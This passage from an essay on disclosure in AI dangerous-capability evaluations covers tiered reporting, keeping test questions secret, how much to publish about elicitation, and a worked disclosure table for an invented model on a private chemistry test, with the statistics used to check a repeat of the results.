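The first of its three tiers is for the public and includes general methods, main findings, limitations and an example question with hazardous details removed. The second is for trusted experts and includes detailed methods and general information about how the evaluator improved the model's performance. The third is for the developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk and covers private datasets and specific model weaknesses.

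Keeping test questions secret also stops models from learning them before they are tested. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with NIST's AI centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones, and that developers of a good test must withhold the data so that no model has seen it. Publishing the questions would let others repeat Scale's results, but later results would mean less.

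These are good reasons to withhold questions and dangerous answers, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of runs, the token limit or the standard error, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The Forum's brief doesn't assign run counts to any tier, so a developer that follows it can publish them.

Elicitation is the hardest case, because a description of how to get the best biological advice from a model could also help someone misuse it. STREAM treats the description as public unless it is sensitive, whereas the Frontier Model Forum puts it in the second tier. The Forum acknowledges that many experts would rather make it public, and suggests as a compromise that developers publish general principles or the number of hours they spent on elicitation. That would help readers judge the effort but would not let them repeat the test. It would be better to publish ordinary settings,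 such as temperature and reasoning effort, and give only the sensitive techniques to an independent party.

Reed and colleagues make a similar argument about example questions. A developer can remove the name of a pathogen and still show how hard the question is. Publishing one question is also much less likely to contaminate a test than publishing all of them.

The Forum's brief allows the amount of disclosure to depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This makes sense because such a claim often supports a release, and there is less dangerous output to hide. But if a company that normally publishes its settings stops doing so, readers may guess that the model did alarmingly well. Publishing a fixed list of details after every test, whatever the result, would avoid this problem.

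### A worked entry

The following entry for an invented model covers the criteria that matter for repeating an evaluation, without revealing any questions. It also includes details that STREAM does not require, such as a hash of the questions and two intervals.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Items | All 240 questions of a private test on planning ordinary chemistry procedures; each asks which of several statements are true |
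| Record of the items | Salted hash of the question file, lodged with a national AI institute on 2 March, before testing |
| Answer key | Written by two chemists with doctorates; two others checked it independently |
| Grading | By a program, with credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one |
| Model version | Checkpoint of 10 March, identical to the released weights; trained refusals active, output filter off |
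| Elicitation | No system prompt or tools; temperature 1; high reasoning effort; limit of 32,000 tokens; one answer per question in each run; prompt chosen on 40 separate practice questions |
| Software | Version, number format and batch size on file with the institute |
| Runs | 10 full runs between 12 and 16 March |
| Mean score | 41.0% |
| 95% interval for these questions | 39.8% to 42.2% |
| 95% interval for questions of this kind | 35.9% to 46.1% |
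| Refusals | 48 of 2,400 answers, scored as wrong; the mean would be 43.0% if all 48 had been right |
| Human baseline | 20 chemists with doctorates, recruited through a professional society, scored 36% (standard error 3 points) on questions in their own fields, with internet access but no AI and up to 30 minutes per question |
| Rule set in advance | The result counts as evidence against the capability only if the upper limit for questions of this kind is below 50% |
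| Outside check | The institute read the questions and prompts, then ran 100 randomly chosen questions 10 times each; its score was 1.4 points below the developer's on the same questions |

The two intervals come from the formula for the variance of a mean score, with an average p_i(1−p_i) of 0.09. The standard error is 0.6 points for the score on these particular questions and 2.6 points for the score on questions of this kind in general. The developer's rule uses the wider interval because the claim is about a capability, not just these 240 questions. The conclusion would hold even if the model could have answered all the refused questions correctly, because the upper limit would be only about 48%.

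The institute's result also fits. With ten runs each on the same 100 questions, two scores that differed only by chance would be within 2.6 points of each other 95% of the time, and these differed by 1.4 points.

A second evaluator with access to all 240 questions could calculate in advance how close a repeat should come to the published score. A single run should fall within 4.0 points of it 95% of the time, and the average of ten runs within 1.7 points. If ten runs averaged 38%, the evaluator should suspect a difference in the set-up and compare the results question by question. A fall on only a few questions, with more refusals on those questions, would suggest a change in the safeguards. A small fall across most of the test would more likely come from the prompt, the reasoning effort or the serving software.
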